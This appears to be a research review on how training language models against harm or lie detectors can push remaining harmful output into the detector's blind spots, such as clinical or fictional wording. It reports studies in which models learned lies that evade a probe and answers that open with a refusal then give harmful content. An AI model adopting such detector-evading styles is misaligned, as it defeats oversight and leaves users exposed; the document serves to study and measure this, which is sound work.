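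*HaloGuard 1.0* comes closest to covering both harmful and harmless uses of these registers. For each narrow type of harm, its developers wrote harmless requests from legitimate angles such as law, history, science and clinical work, keeping much of the alarming vocabulary. Because these requests alone could have taught the guard that scholarly text is safe, the developers also put research pretexts, role-play and narrative frames around both harmful and harmless requests. The smaller version reached an average F1 of 90.9 on seven general test sets, ahead of 87.0 for the best rival, but these averages don't measure how much the treatment of register contributed.

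Narrative text is probably the hardest to rewrite without changing the request, because a scene doesn't have to contain usable instructions. The training data for fiction should therefore include answers too, but Karne retrained the guards only on requests.

Training a guard on equal numbers of harmful and harmless clinical questions removes the base rate from its training data, since most clinical questions are honest. An operator could partly compensate by raising the threshold for flagging requests on subjects where missing a harmful one does less damage.

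Developers could test whether the retraining generalizes by leaving one register, such as legal writing, out of the training data. If training on clinical, scholarly and narrative text also improved recall on harmful legal text, without more false alarms on harmless legal questions, the method could protect against registers developers had not thought to include. Otherwise, they would have to find each blind spot and write new examples for it.

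## What happens when a language model is trained against a detector

Developers use harm detectors to train language models as well as to check them. In training, the detector's verdicts influence what the model learns to write, so a blind spot affects the model's writing as well as letting harmful texts through. In theory, the kinds of harm the detector misses should make up a growing share of the harm that remains.

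### How a detector enters training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to prompts, a scoring system gives each answer a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A harm detector can set part of the reward directly, for example by subtracting a point from every answer it flags. It can also flag answers for closer review by the people who label training data. Their labels then determine the reward, so the detector's mistakes still affect the model, but less directly.

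OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against a safety grader, using a method called safe-completion training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models such as o3 learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. These models sometimes gave full answers to dangerous requests that sounded technical but refused the same requests when they sounded malicious. Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. Two graders each give it a score between 0 and 1. The safety score, s, is lower for more serious violations of the content policy. The other score, h, measures helpfulness, and an answer that declines but offers a safe alternative can still score well on it. The reward is h × s, so a seriously harmful answer gets no reward, however helpful it is.

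Safe-completion training seems to work well. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the reasoning version of GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Those models differ in many ways, so Yuan and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers found the two about equally safe, judging 90% of answers safe with safe-completion training and 87% with refusal training. But they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

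Grading the answer reduces the effect of the request's wording but makes the answer's wording matter more. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness, and the safety grader gives it 0.1 in plain language but 0.7 in scholarly language. A safe alternative scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.09, 0.63 and 0.50, so training would favour the harmful scholarly answer. The published results are broken down by the user's intent and the type of harm, and they don't show whether OpenAI's grader has this blind spot.

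Safe-completion training may also change a model's register for a good reason. It teaches the model to replace working instructions with general guidance, which probably makes its answers more abstract and professional in tone. Register drift, by contrast, changes the wording of answers but leaves them equally harmful.

### Why the remaining harm should change register

The prediction follows from the usual goal of training, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reward and b the strength of the KL penalty. Training tries to maximise

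Σ p(y) × r(y) − b × Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the size of the change. The best p can be found in three steps:

1. Define q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) over all answers. Dividing by Z makes the values of q add up to 1.
2. Solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = b × log( q(y) / p₀(y) ) + b × log Z.
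3. Substitute that into the goal, which becomes b × log Z − b × Σ p(y) × log( p(y) / q(y) ).

Z does not depend on p. The sum in the last step is never negative, and it equals zero only when p and q are the same. The best trained model therefore gives each answer its starting probability times exp(r/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

As a result, training multiplies the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers by exp(difference in reward / b). If two answers are equally harmful and equally useful but the detector flags one less often, training makes that answer more common relative to the other, even if the model contains no representation of the detector.

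In the invented example below, a model can respond to a prompt in three ways. The answers are equally useful, a flag lowers the reward by 1, and b is 0.5, so the average reward is minus the flag rate. The flag rates for the two harmful answers are the rates at which Llama Guard 3 flagged blunt and indirect requests in Karne's experiment. Its rates for clinical answers could be quite different.

| Answer | Before training | Flag rate | exp(−flag rate / 0.5) | After training |
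|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and harmful | 40% | 0.94 | 0.153 | 10% |
| Clinical and harmful | 10% | 0.15 | 0.741 | 12% |
| Harmless | 50% | 0.01 | 0.980 | 78% |

Harmful answers fall from 50% to 22%. But the share of them in clinical wording rises from 20% to 55%, and the detector's recall falls from 78% to 51%, although the detector has not changed. A developer who watched only the flags would see them drop from 40% of answers to 12% and might think the training had worked better than it had. The harmful answers that the detector misses stay at about 11% of all answers.

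A weaker KL penalty can make the outcome better or worse, depending on what else the reward includes. In the last two rows of the next table, harmful answers earn an extra 0.5, as they might if the reward also favoured giving users what they ask for.

| Case | Blunt and harmful | Clinical and harmful | Harmless | Harm the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
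| b = 0.5 | 10% | 12% | 78% | 11% |
| b = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 4% |
| b = 0.5, extra reward for harmful answers | 19% | 23% | 57% | 21% |
| b = 0.1, extra reward for harmful answers | 0.1% | 88% | 12% | 75% |

Without the extra reward, the harmless answer scores best, and a weaker penalty lets the model move further towards it. Harmful answers become rare, and nearly all of those that remain use clinical wording. With the extra reward, the clinically worded harmful answer scores best, at 0.35 against −0.01 for the harmless one, and the model ends up giving it most of the time. The most important question for a developer is therefore whether harmful answers that the detector misses score higher than harmless ones.

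### Preference learning with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a case in which the undetected bad answer gets a higher reward. The detector flagged lies instead of harm, and it helped the labellers instead of setting the reward directly.

They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information given to the model earlier in the conversation. They trained an activation probe to recognise lies on 5% of the examples, using the true labels. For the rest, they simulated labellers who relied on the probe. These labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the probe caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time, as real people might if a false answer sounded better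 and they didn't notice the falsehood.

Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train versions of Llama 3 with up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time. Three conditions largely determined whether the models became honest or learned to evade the probe:

- **The probe's recall.** With a method called GRPO, the models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the probe's recall was below roughly 70% to 75%. In one run with a recall of 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies.
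- **Exploration.** GRPO is an on-policy method, which means that the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. It can therefore discover which lies succeed. DPO, an off-policy method, learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. With DPO, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic levels of recall.
- **The KL penalty.** When the probe's recall was about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception under GRPO close to zero. With a weak one, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. The penalty mattered much less when recall was about 90%.

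The GRPO models became deceptive at a higher probe recall than the rewards alone would suggest. A typical lie earns −1 when caught and 2 when missed, or 2 − 3 × recall on average. This exceeds the 1 earned by the truth only if recall is below one third, yet the models became deceptive when recall was about twice that. They had evidently learned to tell lies that the probe missed more often than usual, since their lies evaded the probe they had trained against with very high probability. A harm detector's average recall could be misleading in the same way. Even if the detector catches 90% of harm overall, a model could learn to use a register in which the detector catches only 15%.

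The models' lies were sometimes still detectable. In one run with a recall of 57%, the model lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these lies scored below the probe's threshold. But many still scored higher than truthful answers usually do, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms. With very weak KL penalties, the answers also became formulaic, so training against a detector can change a model's style as well as its honesty.

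The experiment shows what can happen when labellers reward undetected lies, but not how often real training creates that incentive. It used one dataset and a simple model of labellers, and the Llama models had already learned to be honest before it began. Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size. However, a more accurate reward model, the system that predicts the labellers' preferences during GRPO, generally led to more deception at the same recall, presumably because it could learn about undetected lies even when they were rare. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers who use such detectors aim for a recall above 90%, train off-policy, apply a strong KL penalty towards an honest model and keep a separate detector that isn't used in training.

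A separate detector is useful because real detectors make systematic mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated detectors with random errors restrained cheating on coding tasks at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy. It also found that explanatory prose became more common in cheating answers when a judge penalised cheating.

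### Safety judges as the reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the prediction about harm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus that probability. Two other detectors, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also judged the answers but did not affect the reward.

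Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a confident miss if one of these reference detectors classified it as harmful but Jev gave it a probability of harm below 7%. They compared the first 50 steps of training with the second half, steps 150 to 299. They also tried a yes-or-no version of the reward, which gave 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results of two Llama runs with each reward, using Qwen3Guard as the reference.

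| Reward | Harmful answers | Confident misses, share of all answers | Confident misses, share of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
| Yes or no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| Yes or no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

When the reward was the probability, harm fell sharply, but the harm Jev missed fell more slowly, so it became a larger share of the total. Confident misses became rarer in all 11 of these runs, significantly so in seven, and in most runs their share of the remaining harm rose. This matches the version of the invented example that has no extra reward for harmful answers.

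With the yes-or-no reward, confident misses became more common. The cause is unclear. On harmful prompts, all eight answers in a group received the same reward 92% of the time, so the model had little to learn from, and the few groups with differing rewards produced unusually strong signals. The share of successful attacks on HarmBench fell from 29% to about 16% in both runs, so standard tests would not have revealed the problem.

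The increase was statistically significant only for prompts about physical or mental health, where confident misses rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points. Clinical wording is one possible explanation, since answers to such prompts are more likely to use it. But Lee and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and did not measure the wording of the answers, and a model can discuss medicine in everyday language. They also made this comparison after seeing the data, and the results from gpt-oss-120b showed no significant change on the same prompts.

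Another result more directly suggests a change in style. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, confident misses, as judged by gpt-oss-120b, rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers in one run. Most of these answers opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content, a pattern that Feng and colleagues had found WildGuard likely to miss. Training may therefore have moved the model towards answers its detector was known to miss. The evidence is limited, because the increase in a second run was smaller and not significant, Qwen3Guard's judgments showed no increase in either run, and nobody checked the answers by hand. The model may also have begun learning to refuse without learning to stop after the refusal.

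Human labels suggest that the reference detectors overestimated how much harm was missed. Two people checked 60 answers from two runs with the probability reward, all of which Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final labels marked only 13% as harmful, though the annotators often disagreed (kappa 0.21). But two much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught only one of the 10 confidently passed answers that the final labels marked as harmful. Adding a stronger judge may therefore not remove the blind spot, at least when the harm is this subtle.

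### The detoxification studies of 2021

Training against a detector can also push a model away from a harmless way of writing that the detector flags too often. Researchers found evidence of this in 2021, when they tried to make language models less toxic. Their work concerned insults and hate speech, and it made the models worse at handling dialects.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested several ways to make a model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They removed web pages with high toxicity scores from its training data, rejected outputs that a classifier scored as toxic, and steered the model away from such text as it wrote. Human raters confirmed that the output became less toxic, but after the strongest measures they judged most of the text that still had high toxicity scores to be harmless.

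Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, more so for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. Even before filtering, the model predicted African-American English less well, probably because only 0.07% of the documents in the original training data were in that dialect.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem in GPT-2 with other methods. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' writing found that detoxified models continued prompts in African-American English less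 well and were especially likely to change the subject.

Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the toxicity labels. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mistook harmless text for abuse, and much of the real abuse in the data mentioned minorities. The detectors therefore learned to treat the dialect and mentions of minority groups as signs of toxicity, and the detoxified models avoided both.

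The formula for the best trained model gives the same result when a detector sets the reward. Suppose a detector flags 40% of harmless answers in one dialect and 5% of equivalent answers in another. If each flag subtracts 1 from the reward and b is 0.5, training halves the first dialect's frequency relative to the second. No one has to intend this, and it isn't an attempt by the model to evade the detector. However, the 2021 studies mostly measured how well models could predict or continue a dialect, not how often they would use it. They also used small models that had not learned to follow instructions.

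Later research has found similar biases in the reward models used in preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that their accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4 percentage points lower on average for African-American Language. The models also favoured replies in mainstream English when the user wrote in the dialect. But much of this evidence comes from text that software had converted into the dialect. On pairs written by people, only 6 of the 17 gave higher average scores to the mainstream version. *Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that preference training had little effect on hidden dialect bias in two models, so a reward model's biases don't always change the trained model much.

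Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed 10 families of open models through each stage of training. They sent the models the same requests in Standard English and in other varieties, and measured how closely the replies matched the user's language. On their scale, 0 means no matching and 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did. For informal English, one model's score fell from 0.41 before this training to 0.01 after preference training. The model could still write African-American English when asked, so training had changed how it usually replied more than what it was able to write.

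Kou and colleagues found that preference training also favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African-American English and Singlish. This held in all 10 model families after they adjusted for how likely each reply already was, but their planned analysis showed a clear effect in only two. These models went through general training, not training against a harm detector alone, so register can change for reasons unrelated to harm. Not every reply became formal, since the models still wrote more formally to users who wrote more formally.

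### Drift towards clinical, academic or fictional wording

As of early December 2026, no published experiment has measured whether training a model against a harm detector moves its harmful answers towards clinical, academic or fictional wording. Such a shift could be measured with existing tools, such as the 67 linguistic features that *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses to compare registers.

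The main reason to expect drift is that it requires little. The detector only has to flag one register less often than another at the same level of harm and usefulness, and some detectors miss more harm in indirect requests or in stories. Language models already write fluently in all these registers, so training would only have to make one of them more common. GRPO and similar methods also sample many wordings and reinforce the ones that score well. The refusal openings in the WildGuard run suggest that this process can lead a model to exploit a detector's weakness.

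There are also good reasons for doubt. The largest differences in flag rates come from requests, but training usually grades answers, where harm may be easier to recognise. The course claim and the news-report style each noticeably affected only one of the judges tested.

The formula also treats each answer as something training can adjust separately. But an update that makes blunt harmful answers less likely will probably affect clinical ones too, because the same parameters produce both. If a model learns to recognise a dangerous request and refuse it before choosing any words, all the harmful answers, blunt or clinical, could disappear together.

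A reward that includes helpfulness could also work against drift toward clinical or fictional wording, because someone who asks a plain question may find such an answer less helpful. In the invented example, clinical harm would lose its advantage over blunt harm if its usefulness score were 0.79 lower, which is the difference between the two flag rates. If the user asked for clinical language, the clinical answer would not lose usefulness in this way.

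The results with Jev suggest that drift in the share of harm is more likely than growth in its amount, at least when the reward is a probability and a harmless answer can earn as much as a harmful one. Even a small remainder can matter, though. If a model gives a million answers to harmful prompts, the 0.54% that Jev confidently missed at the end of its main run would be 5,400 answers. If the human labels are more accurate, several hundred of those would actually be harmful.

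## How register drift could be measured

To measure register drift, researchers need a numerical score for register and a comparison model trained without the detector. Linguists developed such a score decades ago, but the comparison is harder because ordinary training also changes how a model writes.

### Biber's dimensions

The linguist Douglas Biber set out the standard method in 1988. It works in three steps:

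1. A program counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar in a text, such as contractions, first-person pronouns, past-tense verbs and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "administration").
2. The program converts each count to a rate, z, measured in standard deviations above or below the average for a reference collection.
3. It multiplies each z by a weight, w, and adds up the results to give the text's score on a dimension.

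score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Biber found the weights by looking for features that rise and fall together across 23 registers. His first dimension runs from "informational" to "involved", where a chat between friends would score. On this dimension, contractions have a weight of 0.90, first-person pronouns 0.74 and nouns −0.80. If a text is one standard deviation below average in contractions and first-person pronouns, one standard deviation above in nouns, and average in everything else, its score is −0.90 − 0.74 − 0.80 = −2.44, towards the informational end.

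Five more dimensions cover narrative, explicit reference, persuasion, abstraction and improvised elaboration. Clinical and scholarly answers should score as informational, and fiction as narrative. But the dimensions may not separate a clinical note from a journal article, since both are dense with nouns. A trained classifier could make finer distinctions. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes one that sorts web pages into 25 registers and gives a confidence score for each label. At one setting, it gave 23.6% of English pages more than one label, so registers can overlap. To study drift, researchers would probably have to train a similar classifier on model answers that people had labelled plain, clinical, scholarly or narrative.

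### Two comparisons of models with people

In September 2025, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave 16 language models the first 500 words of human texts and had them continue in the same style. They then compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. Authors also change style as they go. On average, the second part of the English texts was 1.5 points more informational than the first, and a careless comparison could have blamed a shift of that size on the models. The benchmark therefore divides each model's average shift by a measure of the human one:

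scaled shift = average difference between model and human continuations / standard error of the difference between consecutive human passages

Most models moved the English texts towards informational prose and explicit reference. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, often stayed closer to the human style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest, and its overall shift was about as large as the difference between two passages by the same author.

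The scaled shift is useful for ranking models on the same texts, but it doesn't measure how noticeable a change is. It divides the change by the standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows, so four times as many texts would make the same change look twice as large. A study of drift should also report the change in unscaled points.

The May 2026 framework in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* compares whole collections of texts instead of averages. It treats two texts as similar, with a value near 1, if their 67 rates nearly match, and as dissimilar, with a value near 0, if the rates are far apart. The distance between collections A and B is

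average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

This distance is close to zero when the two collections have the same mix of features. Random halves of a human collection, with 600 texts each, rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Texts from all seven models differed from human texts by more than that in all five registers tested, which included academic writing, news and fiction. To measure drift, researchers could instead compare a model's answers from before and after training. The distance would show whether the style had changed, and Biber's dimensions would show in what direction.

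The features are stable only in texts of about 400 words or more, so short answers must be measured with the classifier or human labels. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, must also stay the same. Milička and colleagues found that ChatGPT's long system prompt changed GPT-3.5's style considerably, but the randomness setting had no systematic effect.

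### Changes of style without a detector

Models tend to make prose more formal even when nobody has asked them to. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after an expert's comments, and the researchers had three language models revise the same drafts using the same comments.

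| Who revised the essay | Change in adjectives | Change in pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| The students | Typically under 5% | Typically under 5% |
| Models, general revision | +57% to +90% | −40% to −60% |
| Models, minimal edits only | +40% to +87% | −31% to −56% |

In a separate trial with 100 participants, essays written with heavy use of a model had 50% fewer pronouns and 14% more nouns than essays written without one.

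Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to contribute to register drift. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises a study by Reinhart and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models used nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did, and present participial clauses ("leaning on the door, she…") 2 to 5 times as often. The base versions of Llama were closer to human writing.

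Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that this training is responsible. He compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 24 features, such as headers and the phrase "delve into", and found no statistically significant difference in any pair. But the average overuse of these features more than doubled in three of the four pairs. The test could easily have missed a real difference, because it used only 24 features and they vary enormously.

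Preference training can also reward technical wording directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon. The reward models favoured the jargon more than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on over half of the pairs. In a sample of the models' training data, people had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer contained it. The reward models may have turned this slight preference into a strong one.

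A developer who compared a model's answers before and after it was trained against a harm detector would probably find more technical, impersonal prose after training, even if the detector had no influence on style. Only a comparison with the same training without the detector can separate the detector's effect from that of the rest of the training.

### What the language-drift theorems cover

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied a related change, in which a model's written reasoning becomes strange or unreadable. They define language drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, which grows as the model gives less probability to text that people would write. They then prove three results:

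- **Reinforcement learning sets no limit on drift.** The proof assumes that the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Any reasoning that leads to the correct answer earns the same reward, however odd its language.
- **Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit.** In this kind of training a model imitates a fixed set of texts, so it can't move arbitrarily far from human language while still imitating them well.
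- **A cap on drift lowers the best possible reward.** For any cap, some looser cap allows a higher maximum. The highest reward requires the model to put all its probability on one answer, while human language spreads it over many.

These results concern what training permits and don't give the amount of drift in a typical run. Sullivan and Koller point out that a practical level of performance may need very little drift. The proofs also leave out the KL penalty.

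The researchers trained three small models on school maths problems using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with five runs for each method. They cut the models' reasoning off at different points and had other models guess the final answer from what remained. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference, probably because it could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma models trained in separate runs from the same starting model also had more trouble following one another's reasoning, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction.

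None of this measures register, since a harmful answer in clinical language can still be readable. A harm detector also scores wording, which the maths reward ignored. Still, the unpredictable direction of the drift suggests a useful test comparing separate training runs. Runs could drift towards either of two registers if the detector scores them alike, but most should drift towards clinical wording if it consistently misses more harm there.

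### An experiment with three kinds of training

A suitable experiment would train copies of the same model on the same prompts, with the same helpfulness reward, KL penalty and number of steps. Only the use of the detector would differ:

- **With the detector:** the reward includes the detector's score for each answer.
- **Without the detector:** the reward leaves the score out.
- **With shuffled scores:** the detector scores several answers to the same prompt, and a program hands those scores out among the answers at random.

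Shuffling keeps the same scores for each prompt but breaks their link to the wording. It is needed because even meaningless rewards can change a model. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the language model OLMo-2 with random rewards on a fixed set of answers to arithmetic problems. Its accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points over 16 runs. An earlier version gained only 2.9 points from the same answers and rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews similar results and finds that they differ between model families, so researchers can't assume what random scores will do to the model they are testing.

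Some evidence suggests that a model's habits of expression respond differently to real and random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted how often a Qwen model used computer code in its reasoning. Rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles made the model use code less often, while random rewards had no significant effect.

Shuffled scores aren't a perfect control, though. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trained pairs of identical models in which one copy's rewards depended on its answers and the other received the same rewards whatever it answered. The copies with control over their rewards answered "10" in 4,039 of 4,096 episodes, and the others did so in 634. A model trained on shuffled scores will likewise practise different answers from one trained on real scores, probably including more harmful ones.

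### Testing and grading the answers

Every copy would answer the same new requests before and after training. The requests should be in plain language, so that any clinical wording in an answer comes from the model and not from the user, and should include harmless ones on the same subjects.

People who know the field would grade how much usable harm each answer contains, without knowing which copy wrote it. An automatic safety judge could help with the volume, but only after a test showed that changes of style flipped no more of its verdicts than its noise floor. Having a language model first rewrite every answer in plain words could keep style from influencing the graders, but the rewrite could also add or remove harm. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion even when told to correct only its grammar.

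Other people, or the register classifier, would label each answer's register without seeing the harm grades. The analysis must then treat the register scores of harmful and harmless answers separately. A second detector, never used in training, would also score every answer. If the training detector's recall falls on answers that people grade as harmful, but the second detector's recall doesn't, the model has probably drifted into a blind spot specific to the training detector.

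A change in subject matter could look like drift. Suppose a model starts with 50 harmful medical answers, 20 of them in clinical wording, and 50 harmful answers about weapons, all in plain wording. If training removes 30 of the weapons answers, the clinical share rises from 20% to 29% (20 out of 70), although the wording of the remaining answers is the same. Researchers should compare the copies within each subject or weight the subjects equally. They should do the same for severity, since safer answers may also sound more professional.

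### The estimate, with an example

The estimate of drift is the change with the detector minus the change without it:

(share after − share before, with the detector) − (share after − share before, without it)

The table gives invented shares of answers in clinical wording.

| Answers | Before training | With detector | Without detector | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15% | 30% | 20% | 21% |
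| Harmless | 25% | 29% | 28% | 28% |

For harmful answers, the estimate is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would have given 15 points, including the 5 that come from ordinary training. For harmless answers, the estimate is 4 − 3 = 1 point, so most of the detector's effect is on harmful text. Replacing the second bracket with the change under shuffled scores gives 15 − 6 = 9 points for harmful answers, nearly the same result.

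Researchers should report counts as well as shares, because clinically worded harm can become rarer even as its share of all harm rises. The harm that Jev missed changed in a similar way, becoming rarer while making up a larger share of the harm that remained.

### How many answers the experiment needs

The main practical difficulty is that harmful answers become rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

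n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

harmful answers. For a rise from 20% to 30%, this is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. If only 1% of a copy's answers are harmful, it has to write about 29,000 to produce them. A rise from 20% to 25% would need about 1,090 harmful answers and 109,000 samples. Llama's main run against the judge Jev ended with 3% of its answers harmful by an automatic count, and at that rate about 9,700 samples would be enough for the larger difference.

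People can't read 29,000 answers carefully, but a judge can select the ones they should read. If 290 of the answers are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the graders will get about 287 harmless answers along with the harmful ones it catches. They should also read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag, because it may miss clinically worded harm more often than plainly worded harm. If it catches 90% of the plain harm but only 70% of the clinical harm, a true rise in the clinical share of harmful answers from 20% to 30% will look like a rise from 16% to 25%.

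The calculation assumes that all answers are independent, but answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so it is better to use many different requests than many answers to a few. Training runs also vary. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes 60 runs that began with the same small model and prompts but ended in very different styles, from a human-like voice to strings of hyphenated words. The models in that informal project chose their own rewards, so the variation was probably unusually large.

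Collecting more answers from one run doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Suppose the clinical share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs of the same training. With one run of each kind, this variation alone gives the difference between them a standard error of about 7 points, so a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. Five runs of each kind reduce the standard error to about 3 points.

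### Which results would count as drift

Researchers should measure the detector's recall in each register before training and write down which register they expect to gain. Otherwise, with several registers and many linguistic features to choose from, they would probably find some change that looked like drift.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers move towards the register the detector misses, more than in either comparison and in most runs | For drift |
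| A detector with a different blind spot moves them towards a different register | Strong evidence for drift |
| The shares match those in both comparisons, within a narrow margin | Against drift of any important size |
| Harmful and harmless answers shift equally | Ambiguous: the detector may favour a general style, or a rewarded style may have spread |
| Shuffled scores produce the same shift | Ambiguous: the shift may come from noisy rewards, not from the detector's judgments |
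| Clinical answers become more common but also less harmful | Ambiguous: the model may be giving safer, more general advice |
| Too few harmful answers remain | No conclusion about their register |

A finding of "no significant difference" would not be enough evidence against drift. With 290 harmful answers from each copy and a clinical share of 20% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 6.5 percentage points either way, so drift of 5 points would still be possible. With 1,090 answers from each copy, the margin falls to about 3.4 points, before allowing for variation between runs.

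### Monitoring ordinary training

Developers rarely train a large model three times to answer one question, but they can look for warning signs in a single run. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced an unusual verbal habit in ChatGPT, whose use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

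OpenAI compared answers that the model wrote to the same task during training, checking whether those that mentioned goblins or gremlins received higher rewards than those that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but as mentions of goblins increased in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality.

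A developer could run the same check on a harm detector using answers already saved from training. For each prompt with both plain and clinical answers of similar harmfulness, the developer would compare the detector's scores. If the clinical answers consistently score as safer, training rewards drift toward clinical wording, even if the model's register hasn't changed yet. This check needs human harm grades for a sample of answers, but no additional training.

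The developer could also give a fixed set of requests to each saved version of the model and track the register of harmful and harmless answers. A widening gap between the results of the training detector and those of a detector kept out of training would be a reason to have people read more of the answers the training detector passes. These measurements can help identify what to investigate, but they can't prove that the detector caused a change without a comparison run.

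Timing matters because developers often reuse a model's answers to train its successor. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's training data, and had started training the model before it discovered the cause. Harmful answers in a register the detector misses could enter later training data in the same way, because filtering with the same detector would not remove them.
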